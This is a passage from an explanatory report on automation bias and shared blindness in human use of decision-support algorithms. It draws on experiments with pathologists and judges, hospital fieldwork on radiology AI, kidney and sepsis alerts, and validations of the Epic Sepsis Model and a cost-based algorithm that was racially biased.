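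Anchoring matters for groups because it moves everyone in the same direction. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. If 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells and the AI's estimate is 40%, an expert whose own estimate was correct would move up by about 9 points (0.44 × 20), to 29%, which is above the threshold. Averaging the estimates of ten experts would partly cancel their individual errors but would not remove this 9-point shift.

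More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a colleague's confidence in an AI-assisted estimate is poor evidence that the colleague checked it independently.

### Judges who read the same risk score

In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) randomly assigned 340 American judges to one of four versions of a drug case. The defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and the file either included or omitted risk assessment information. Each judge chose between probation, jail and prison. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the probabilities of jail or prison.

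| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The same information made judges harsher towards the poor defendant and more lenient towards the affluent one. The researchers suggest that judges first treated poverty as a partial excuse and that the risk information led them to treat it as a sign of future crime. The experiment did not measure the judges' reasoning, so this remains a hypothesis.

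The average probability of incarceration across the two defendants was about 53% with or without the risk information. A court that monitored only its overall incarceration rate would have seen no effect.

A panel could make the disparity worse. If three such judges voted separately and the majority decided, the poor defendant's probability of incarceration would rise from about 44% to 67%, an increase of 23 percentage points, compared with 15 for a single judge. This is because majority voting magnifies a leaning the judges share, even though it cancels errors that differ between them.

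The experiment measured the score's influence on sentencing, not error, because the researchers had planted no fault in the score and no sentence was objectively correct. They also chose a case that could reasonably lead to either probation or incarceration, which gave the score more room to influence the decision.

Judges may also overlook the same facts because they use the same shortcuts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, describes an experiment on bail decisions by Dhami and Ayton in which a simple rule based on two factors best predicted the decisions of 75.5% of participants. If colleagues on a court rely on the same two factors, they may all fail to notice that a risk score was based on the wrong person's criminal record.

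The review found little sign in studies of real courts that judges over-rely on software. In a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

### How invented cases differ from real ones

Invented cases often leave out information that would help a professional catch a fault. Vinas and colleagues gave physicians no medical histories or test results, which a doctor treating a real patient could use to question a label. Skeem and colleagues expect the effect of risk information to be weaker in court, where judges see fuller files and meet the people involved.

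Other simplifications make people seem to perform better in experiments than they do at work. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that participants in studies of reoffending usually receive a short list of relevant facts, while judges must also sort through police reports, victims' statements and other material of uneven value. In one well-known study, by Dressel and Farid, laypeople learned immediately whether each prediction was right. Predictions were much less accurate in studies without this feedback.

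Planted errors are also common in these experiments. Thirty per cent of the later suggestions to Dratsch's radiologists were wrong. Users might lose trust within weeks in a system that errs so often, but they could learn to stop checking one that fails once in a thousand cases. Experiments with 40 or 60 cases are too short to test such rare failures.

Some simulations come closer to clinical work. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, intensive-care doctors examined mannequins and patient data in six sepsis scenarios before prescribing treatment. But a researcher played the bedside nurse, so the doctor had no real colleague who might make the same mistake.

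### Judging before seeing the output

People who record their own judgement before seeing a system's output have something to compare it with. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers responded to teaching scenarios either before or after seeing an AI's recommendation. Those who responded first were less susceptible to misleading advice. The researchers note that people who answer first could also cling to their answer when the AI is right.

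Both effects appear in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In one condition, participants decided whether two faces matched and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted them. When the AI was wrong, 74% of their first answers were right, and they kept 84% of those after seeing the contradiction, so they ended up right in about 62% of these cases. When the AI was right, they disagreed with it in 11% of cases and kept their wrong answer in 41% of those. Overall performance did not differ significantly from the condition with ordinary advice.

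When the AI was wrong, participants independently made the same mistake in 26% of cases, and judging first did not help them there because the AI's answer matched their own. When the AI was right, their initial error rate was only 11%, which suggests that the same faces were hard for both the participants and the AI.

An AI can reinforce an expert's wrong first judgement by agreeing with it. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found that pathology experts relied more on an AI when its output resembled their own mistaken estimate. They also describe Rosenbacke's study of ear infections, in which almost no physicians revised a wrong judgement that an AI had confirmed. Such cases made up two-thirds of the errors in that study. A colleague who agrees with a wrong diagnosis can have the same effect.

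Judging a case before seeing the software's assessment is therefore most useful when people and software make mistakes on different cases. It may also benefit patients. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to AI-assisted diagnosis disappeared when doctors made their own assessment before looking at the AI's.

Software can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, leaving the professional to judge alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. The 181 who had never used decision support were 12 percentage points less accurate with the AI's predictions than without them. Withholding some predictions recovered only three of those points, and these clinicians' rate of false negatives, such as missed diagnoses, was 13 points higher than without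 AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Clinicians who had used decision support before were nine points less accurate with the AI's predictions, and withholding some predictions recovered all nine points.

### Clinicians' fears and their behaviour

Many clinicians worry about relying too much on AI. In March 2026, the research firm Ipsos surveyed 355 American clinicians for the health information company Wolters Kluwer, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026). The survey defined deskilling as over-reliance on AI that weakens people's skills and their ability to spot inaccurate or poor recommendations. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 74% of clinicians (77% of doctors and 70% of nurses) expected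 deskilling to be one of the greatest risks.

But 73% were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without consulting an outside source, so at least 47% expressed both this confidence and a fear of deskilling. They may have thought that deskilling would affect other people but not them.

About 77% of the clinicians also said they take steps to verify AI outputs. Lyell's students had a drug reference in the software and instructions to use it, yet they missed 78% of the dangerous medicines that the alerts failed to flag. The comparison is loose because the students were less experienced than the clinicians and used a different kind of tool, but it still gives reason to doubt that people who intend to verify will do so every time. Healthcare Dive notes that Wolters Kluwer sells its own AI decision support, so it has a commercial interest in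 how clinicians choose and check such tools.

Neither the survey nor these experiments measured deskilling. A person can follow a wrong output on the first day of using the software, before losing any skill. To detect a loss, researchers would have to test clinicians working without the software, both before they start using it and after months of use.

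## Fieldwork in hospitals and a public agency

In an experiment, the researcher decides in advance who sees a system's output, when and with whom, but in a workplace the staff settle this among themselves, often without writing it down. Researchers study such habits through ethnography. They spend months with a group, watching its members work, sitting in on their meetings and asking about what happened.

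An ethnographer on the imagined ward could see a nurse type the breathing rate into a note because the numeric field is slow to open. At the morning handover, she could notice three clinicians discussing the sepsis score without mentioning when anyone last counted the patient's breaths. In the staff room, she could hear a nurse complain about the software, and later see the same nurse say nothing when a manager praises it. She would find it much harder to count the faults that everybody missed, because she usually has no better way to detect them than the staff do.

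### Radiologists in three departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at an American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They spent more than 500 hours there over ten months, starting in January 2019, and took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses.

Three departments used AI, one to look for lung cancer on CT scans, another to look for breast cancer on mammograms, and the third to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays. Bone age measures how mature a child's skeleton is, and doctors use it to decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. The published results for all three tools were close to those of radiologists, and their outputs came without explanations.

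The radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the AI's result, an order that several experiments support. Their opinion and the AI's result disagreed in most cases. Judging first gave the radiologists something to compare the result with, but it did not show them how to handle a disagreement that nobody could explain. "I have no idea what it's thinking," one breast radiologist said of a mark the AI had placed on tissue that looked normal to her.

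| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scans in thin slices, with many settings and views | Mammograms from two angles, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray and a textbook of standard images |
| Radiologists' doubt before seeing the AI's result | High | High | Fairly low |
| AI's output | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes over suspected cancers | An age in years and months |
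| Usual response to a disagreement | Investigated it and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at it and dismissed it | Looked at the same images again and kept the original answer |

Lung radiologists search for nodules, small lumps that can be hidden behind a rib or look like the hundreds of harmless white circles on a scan. When the AI marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps "AI interrogation practices". In one case, the AI marked three areas that a radiologist had not. After investigating, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. He still did not know why the AI had marked them, but he could check the marks against the scan.

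The breast radiologists each evaluated more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on the average case. Their AI marked many calcium deposits and scars that they knew were harmless, and over the years they had learned to dismiss its marks quickly. If it left a suspicious area unmarked, they would not cancel a biopsy for that reason. As a result, the AI changed very few diagnoses, even though they opened it for every patient.

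In the bone-age department, the radiologists compared each X-ray with standard images spaced about a year apart. The AI gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, a precision they could not reproduce or defend to a colleague. Two of them once debated whether the AI was using the wrist bones, and neither knew. The developers' method could produce a map of the areas that had influenced each answer, but Urbanside's version did not include these maps.

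Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the lung radiologists engaged with the AI: it reduced their doubts, they had enough time to investigate, and CT scans gave them more ways to check a claim. Seniority and enthusiasm do not seem to explain the difference, since senior and junior radiologists used the tools similarly and all three departments welcomed new technology. But the departments differed in several ways, so the study cannot show which reason mattered most.

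Every radiologist clicked to see the AI's result, so managers relying on a computer log might have counted the AI as a second reader of every mammogram. But the radiologists barely considered what it marked.

### What the managers' test results left out

Before buying an AI tool, managers usually look at its accuracy in tests, which compare its answers with the "ground truth", the answers that the developers treat as correct. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* describes how the same three researchers watched managers at a leading healthcare organisation pilot five AI tools over 11 months. All five had impressive published results, but none met the managers' expectations in practice.

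In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf trace the disappointment partly to the labels used as ground truth. They distinguish "know-what", the answer an expert gives, from "know-how", the practices used to reach it. A label records only the answer. For example, a scan might be labelled "nodule" with no record that the radiologist changed the contrast twice, checked an older scan and was still unsure. The developers had trained and tested the tools on such labels, so they treated uncertain opinions as facts.

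A hypothetical calculation shows how much this can hide. Suppose experts label scans as "cancer" or "no cancer" and get 10% of them wrong. A tool gives the same answer as the label 95% of the time, whether or not the label is right. The tool is correct when it matches a right label or contradicts a wrong one, so its true accuracy is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, or 86%.

The tool's advertised accuracy would be 95%. It would also repeat 95% of the experts' mistakes, so as a second reader it would catch only one in twenty of them. In the joint-miss formula, the correlation between the experts' errors and the tool's would be about 0.78, because the tool learned from the experts.

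Some developers use better labels. The lung and breast tools at Urbanside were trained on data about patients' long-term outcomes. The published studies of the bone-age tool, by contrast, compared it with radiologists' opinions. In more than 95% of cases, the tool and the radiologists agreed on whether a child's bone age was normal. Yet Urbanside's radiologists disagreed with the exact age it gave in most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed. Both results can be true because two estimates can differ by a year and still fall within the normal range. But a manager who had read only the published figure would not have expected such frequent disagreement.

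The managers in the pilots found the problem by trying the tools on their own cases, seeing them fall short and then asking where the labels came from. This is evidence that a local trial can reveal a fault that is not apparent from published results, provided that somebody has time to run it and is free to report that the tool fell short.

### Two hospitals with the same kidney alert

Radiologists saw the AI's answer beside their own, but in many hospitals an algorithm works in the background and staff hear about a patient only if it raises an alert. *Dismembering organisation* (Bailey, Pierides and colleagues, 2020) reports a three-year study of such an alert in two English hospitals.

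The alert warns of acute kidney injury, sudden and potentially fatal damage that affects up to 15% of patients admitted to hospital in England. The National Health Service made the alert compulsory for acute hospitals in 2015. The algorithm compares the level of creatinine, a waste product, in a patient's blood with an earlier baseline, which may be in another health provider's records or may not exist. It sometimes flags patients who do not have the condition and misses others who do.

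| Problem | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A prompt in the electronic record asks a member of staff to confirm the diagnosis | A specialist nurse checks every alert before telling the ward |
| Missed case | Ward staff have to notice it themselves | The hospital's own algorithm aims to miss none, at the cost of more false alarms |
| No baseline | Ward staff have to notice and search for one | A specialist nurse helps to decide whether to search or to act at once |

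Hospital X had the more advanced computer system, which sent alerts and instructions straight to staff throughout the building. Its assessment unit analysed about 200 blood samples a day, of which about 40 were possible cases. One person might order a test, another take the blood and a third read the result. If the algorithm missed a patient, none of them received a prompt, and someone would have had to find that patient among about 160 others who had no alert.

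The hospital tried to close this gap with a "safety huddle", a meeting that each ward held twice a day at shift handover. Staff added kidney injury to a checklist that also covered problems such as sepsis and falls. The huddles worked better on some wards than on others. Wards struggled to find somebody with the time and knowledge to lead them, and discussing kidney injury did not always result in prompt action.

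The computer system also gave managers incomplete information. It recorded the time of each alert, so they could measure how quickly staff responded to the patients it had detected, but it had no such record for the patients it missed. The hospital's response times could therefore improve every month without anyone learning whether the algorithm was missing fewer patients.

At Hospital Y, two specialist nurses read all of the algorithm's output, confirmed the real cases and advised the wards. If a patient had no baseline, they could decide for themselves how urgent the case was. This arrangement made it clear who was responsible for checking, but it depended on two people, who could not be on every ward at once.

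Bailey and colleagues use the term "algorithmic work" for what people do to keep an algorithm functioning, as distinct from caring for patients. They call Hospital X "dismembered" because its algorithm acted first and its staff could only react. Their evidence explains well how a missed patient could escape everyone's attention there, but not whether more patients did, because the article gives no count of missed cases and no comparison of patient outcomes. They also observed Hospital X for 28 days and Hospital Y for only nine. They reconstructed Hospital Y's process mainly from interviews and conversations with the two nurses and others who helped set it up, who may have described it as tidier than it was.

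### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch usable

Nurses also acted as intermediaries between doctors and software at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, which uses a deep-learning system called Sepsis Watch to estimate which emergency patients are developing sepsis. The system went live in November 2018, according to Experientia's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how the hospital fitted it into daily work. Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone".

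Rapid response nurses, who normally help when a patient suddenly gets worse, passed the system's warnings to doctors in the emergency department. This upset the usual relationship between the two professions, because nurses were now telling doctors which patients needed attention. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that the doctors were sometimes indifferent or suspicious. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, had no good answer when they asked why the system had flagged a patient.

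The nurses made the warnings acceptable by developing new routines for passing them on and, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, by using what they knew about the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", by which they mean mending the working relationships and flows of information that a new technology has broken.

This kind of repair resembles Snook's practical drift, except that it moves practice towards safety. It carries a similar risk, because people elsewhere in the organisation may not know it is happening. A manager who sees doctors responding to the warnings may give the software all the credit. If another hospital then buys the software without giving its nurses time for the same work, doctors there may ignore the warnings. Elish warns that people often overlook what front-line staff contribute to such systems.

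Elish co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) with members of the Duke team behind Sepsis Watch, so she was not a detached observer. Working closely with them probably gave her better access to the hospital, but it may have made her more sympathetic to the project. Her account is stronger evidence about the work the nurses did than about whether the system was worth that work.

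### A failing project that continued

The nurses at Duke put effort into a system that their hospital believed was useful. In a Scandinavian public agency, staff and managers kept a system going even though many of them had seen that it did not work. Plesner and Justesen followed this project for nearly a year in 2018 and 2019 (*Digitalize and deny*, 2023).

The agency's managers wanted an algorithm to sort citizens who telephoned for help. Each caller would enter a personal identification number, and the algorithm would use the person's data to predict the type of caller. The system would show an icon on the employee's screen to prepare them for the call, and it would match callers with employees who had the right skills. Plesner and Justesen interviewed managers and caseworkers before and after the launch and listened to more than 200 calls.

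The telephone case is useful because the researchers recorded what people said about the fault as they carried on, although misjudging a call does less harm than missing sepsis.

During the design phase, people worked on everything except the algorithm's accuracy. The data scientist said that his colleagues had not made clear what problem they wanted to solve, and that very little of the agency's data was usable. When a manager and another member of the project group tried to explain how the algorithm weighted its data, they gave up and admitted they couldn't. Managers learned early on that the algorithm would be much less accurate than they had hoped, but they kept preparing for the launch, drawing diagrams of ideal calls and touring the offices with a slide presentation. Staff thought about their own roles, and one team won a contest to choose the icons. Even an employee who was considering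 resigning did not criticise the predictions, but objected to the icons and the drive for standardisation. Plesner and Justesen call this "acting anyway".

After the launch, people looked for signs of success. Many employees did not notice the icons, and managers described some of these employees as resistant to change. Months later, a manager sat beside an employee and saw that no icons appeared on her screen. Someone had failed to activate the algorithm on some workstations, and the employees who used them had not noticed. Meanwhile, the agenda for the weekly meetings regularly included a request for examples of how the algorithm had helped. At one meeting, a team leader presented a graph of shorter calls with the words "loud applause". The employees explained that many callers that week had reached the wrong unit, so staff had passed them on. Other employees told the researchers that the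 algorithm was usually right, but one based this on a gut feeling. Another was happy to see the icons because she had been on the winning team.

Once the algorithm was fully running, Plesner and Justesen compared the icons with what callers wanted and told the managers that the two rarely matched. The managers blamed a new accounting system and the variety of citizens' problems. In another interview, one manager said the project group had listened to calls itself and already realised that the project "does not match reality at all". The manager then described plans to seek funding for a second version. When no icon appeared on her screen, one employee supposed she had answered the telephone too quickly. Many others ignored the icons and talked to callers as they always had.

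### Pluralistic collective ignorance

Plesner and Justesen call this pattern "pluralistic collective ignorance". It was collective because almost everyone helped keep the failure from having consequences, and pluralistic because they did so in different ways and for different reasons, such as pride in being first, loyalty to a team, self-blame, or a wish to get on with the day's calls. Slides and graphs contributed to it by keeping attention on what the project might achieve. The researchers use "ignorance" to include denial, in which people see a problem but do not draw the obvious conclusion from it.

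The term is easy to confuse with pluralistic ignorance, but silence was not the main problem here. The employees contradicted the team leader's graph in front of everyone, but the project continued. A rule encouraging staff to speak up would therefore have achieved little unless someone also had to decide what to do about their objections.

Other scholars have argued that managers sometimes avoid inconvenient knowledge on purpose. Plesner and Justesen offer their concept as an alternative, but their evidence does not rule out deliberate avoidance. They relied on what people did and said, and chose not to look for hidden motives. One manager told them the project had brought the unit praise and attention from outside. A manager who wanted to protect that reputation could have deliberately kept the project going and explained it in the same words. Perrow, who emphasised power over culture,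 would probably have asked who stood to lose if the project stopped.

The employees may also have protected the project by ignoring the icons. Wrong predictions seldom affected how they treated callers, so citizens had little reason to complain about them. If the employees had followed every icon, the service might have become bad enough for managers to notice.

Plesner and Justesen say they cannot tell how common such denial is, and that it need not always be harmful, since nobody knows at the start which troubled projects will eventually work. That argument is reasonable for an experiment with telephone calls, but a hospital takes a much greater risk when it uses an unreliable score on patients while waiting for version 2.0.

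### Who questions a tool

The employees who saw the algorithm fail on their own screens could not cancel it. *To Question or Accept?* (2018), by the organisations researcher Callen Anthony, concerns how status differences influence whether people question a new technology for producing knowledge. Her later article, *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (2021), concerns "black boxing", which means using a tool's results without examining how it arrives at them.

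Dividing work by rank can encourage black boxing. *Accommodating Machine Learning Algorithms in Professional Service Firms* (Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring, 2024) cites Anthony's 2021 article among research on how firms create separate tasks for a new technology. Most professionals then never use the technology directly, and it affects only small, often junior groups. In a law firm, for example, a trainee might run contracts through review software and give a partner a summary. The trainee sees that the software had trouble reading a badly scanned page but may not realise that the page contained an important clause. The partner would know what clause to expect but never sees the page, so neither knows enough to question the result.

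The partner also has more power to act, because senior professionals in law and accounting firms own the business together and, as Faulconbridge and colleagues note, can approve or block changes to it. The people best able to stop a faulty tool may therefore be the ones who use it least.

The fieldwork only partly supports an explanation based on status. At Urbanside, senior and junior radiologists treated the AI much the same way. They belonged to one profession, looked at the same scans and had the authority to overrule the AI. Status mattered more at Duke, where a nurse had to persuade a doctor, and in the public agency, where managers could describe an employee's indifference to the icons as resistance to change. Hospital Y's specialist nurses had less formal status than the doctors they advised, but checking the algorithm was officially their job. Giving someone that job may matter more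 than rank, although a few workplaces are not enough to establish this.

### Professionals who ignore or bypass software

Almost nobody in these studies followed the software without question. Breast radiologists dismissed their tool, lung radiologists investigated theirs, and caseworkers forgot about theirs. Bailey and colleagues also cite research in which the kidney alert irritated clinicians, who found ways to bypass it. In the experiments on prescribing and mammograms, by contrast, wrong outputs often misled people.

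This is partly because professionals at work have time to learn a tool's mistakes. The breast radiologists had seen false marks for years. Their experience is good evidence against the view that people who use automation inevitably become too trusting.

Observers mainly learn about a tool's errors when somebody disagrees with it. Urbanside's lung radiologists scrutinized the AI's result when it contradicted them and moved on quickly when it agreed. One said that if neither she nor the AI saw any nodules, "then okay, we're good!" If both had missed the same nodule, she would have felt more confident and the observer would have recorded a smooth case. Lebovitz and colleagues could not identify such cases because they had no full record of what later happened to patients. The fieldwork therefore provides little evidence about omission errors, the kind that best fits shared blindness.

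Ignoring a tool protects patients from its false alarms, but it also discards correct warnings. The Urbanside study cannot show whether the breast radiologists were right to dismiss so much of the AI's output. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of an area that the AI had left unmarked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged it harmless. The AI may have been right, but nobody could be sure without knowing the patient's later health.

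In RSNA's 2025 press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, said that "we're stuck between distrust and dependence". Both occurred at Urbanside, where the breast radiologists dismissed the AI, while a lung radiologist whose AI results failed to load put the scan aside, telephoned a technician and then reluctantly finished her report without the results.

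### Few sites and involved observers

The detailed findings come from a handful of workplaces, and the researchers chose some of them because they were unusual. Urbanside was a wealthy teaching hospital with leading experts. Plesner and Justesen picked their agency for its ambitious digital projects, then wrote about one that failed, although others there had succeeded. Such cases show how a pattern can develop, but not how often it does.

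An ethnographer's findings also depend on what she notices and how she interprets it. Two observers could watch the same caseworker ignore an icon, and one might call it denial and the other common sense. Researchers can also change what they study. When Plesner and Justesen showed managers that the icons rarely matched the calls, they gave them evidence that the agency might never have collected itself. The managers' plans for a second version are more striking because they had seen this evidence, but the researchers were no longer only observing.

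The observations are also getting old. Bailey and colleagues collected their data between 2015 and 2017, and the Urbanside and Scandinavian fieldwork ended in 2019. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a 2026 review, notes that most studies still test algorithms in isolation instead of watching radiologists use them, so more recent work does not seem to have provided many newer observations. Newer systems can produce a written explanation with their answer. With such a system, Sarro could have given the emergency doctors a reason for a sepsis warning, but both professions might have accepted a plausible reason without checking whether it was true.

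## Records of hospital algorithms whose faults went unnoticed

At Urbanside, Lebovitz and colleagues had no full record of what later happened to patients. Electronic health records can help fill this gap because they store each score, when it was produced, and much of the patient's later treatment. Researchers can use them to count errors that nobody noticed at the time.

To judge whether a system's users overlooked a fault, it helps to know how widely and how long hospitals used the system, what the fault was, who found it and with what data, and why the users did not notice it.

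### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. According to Fierce Healthcare, 170 Epic customers, which ran hundreds of hospitals, were using the model by 2021.

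Hospitals had relied on the model for about three years when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan Medical School published what they described as its first independent validation. They examined about 38,500 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%).

The Michigan researchers' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

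At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had the condition. These rates imply that staff received alerts in about 6,900 stays, about 6,100 of them false alarms, and received none for about 1,700 patients with sepsis.

Epic replied that the threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to flag many possible cases, and that hospitals had to tune the model before using it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* describes correspondence in which the company objected that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and had ignored two published studies of the model.

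The hospital's choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUC, because the AUC is calculated across every possible threshold. Raising the threshold would have cut false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more septic patients.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also argued the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The Michigan researchers had reported that the model caught, and clinicians missed, 7% of septic patients. Since 183 is 7% of 2,552, both sides seem to have been describing the same people. Staff would have had to respond to alerts in about 38 stays to find each one.

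### Why the scores looked right to doctors

Doctors who looked back at their septic patients would have seen high scores, so even a model this weak could have been hard to catch. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital and calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

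| Scores included | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before that point and before clinicians ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About four in five septic patients had set off one of the model's alerts by the time they went home or died. Only one in five had done so before they met the definition of sepsis and before anyone ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which can rise in severe infection. For about three quarters of the septic patients it flagged, the model's first alert therefore came too late to add much to what clinicians knew. Before patients had met the definition or had any of these orders, the model's scores predicted sepsis slightly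 worse than chance.

The model's inputs help to explain this. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor among the likely causes of its poor performance. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Jenna Wiens, a researcher on the 2024 study, suspected that some of the data reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. A doctor who ordered antibiotics and then saw the score rise could take this as confirmation that the patient had sepsis, although her order had helped to raise the score.

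The 2024 analysis treats an order as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, which will sometimes be wrong. Earlier scores are also based on less information, so any model would be expected to lose some accuracy. But after a fall to 0.47, the scores would have been of little use to a doctor.

Sepsis is also hard to judge as it develops. Karandeep Singh, another of the Michigan researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of it afterwards but often not at the time. A nurse who received a false alarm could not be sure it was false until hours or days later, perhaps after her shift.

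Managers and data analysts had a better chance of noticing the fault than bedside staff. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that administrators could see the model's full formula and inputs on their own systems. If so, an analyst could have noticed that antibiotics were among the inputs and asked what the score added once a doctor had prescribed them. Hospitals also held the records needed to repeat Michigan's test. The fault therefore meets the detectability condition for shared blindness more clearly for the hospital as an organisation than for ward staff.

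It is harder to tell whether the remaining conditions hold, because records show that a fault persisted but not what staff believed about it. A doctor who dismissed an alert may have thought the model was poor, already been treating the patient, or been too busy to look. The log entry is the same in all three cases. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the model sent so many alerts that doctors tuned them out or hospitals turned them off. These doctors and hospitals had noticed the false alarms, but they may still have been unaware of the septic patients who set off no alert.

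### The revised model

Epic began developing a second version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

Wong and colleagues tested the newer version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It beat the original at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. The original's accuracy therefore depended heavily on where it was used, and its best result was above the range Epic had claimed. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the original did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were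 more common.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area. They ran it without showing its scores to clinicians. On the same patients, its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three definitions of sepsis they used. This gives some support to Epic's complaint about the definition in the 2021 study.

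The choice of what to count matters at least as much. Most studies test whether each patient's highest score separates septic patients from the rest, but a nurse has to respond to one alert at a time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same hospital stays both per patient and per prediction in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from Tufts Medicine, another Boston-area hospital group.

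| Study of the second version | Retrained on local patients | AUC by patient's highest score | AUC by individual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85, for sepsis within 12 hours |
| Dutta and colleagues (Sepsis-3) | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84, for sepsis within 8 hours |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 0.62, for sepsis within 8 hours |

At Tufts, researchers found about six false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted individual scores. A manager could read the first figure in a report while nurses dealt with a rate closer to the second. The Tufts hospitals had not retrained the model, which probably explains part of why their results differed from the others.

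A good result can hide cases of sepsis that both the software and the clinicians missed. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If the software gave a septic patient a low score and no clinician treated the infection, the study counted the score as correct. The researchers acknowledge that their definition left out untreated cases. Alerts can also prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which would make the software look more accurate, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version was introduced.

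In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the first version of its sepsis model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second. A meta-analysis of 22 external validations, described in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, found that the model's average AUC was 0.65. Epic replied that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a fair point about its current product, but the results still matter for hospitals that run the old one. Some of these hospitals may have tested it and been satisfied, but Epic's count does not distinguish them from hospitals that never checked.

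### An algorithm that predicted costs

Unlike the sepsis model, which made poor predictions, another widely used algorithm did harm because it predicted the wrong thing. American health systems used it to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, and it affected millions of people. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

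The algorithm examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* used the predicted cost of a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needed. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them. The paper compared patients' scores with signs of uncontrolled illness and found that the bias cut the number of Black patients selected for extra help by more than half. It also found that correcting the bias would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

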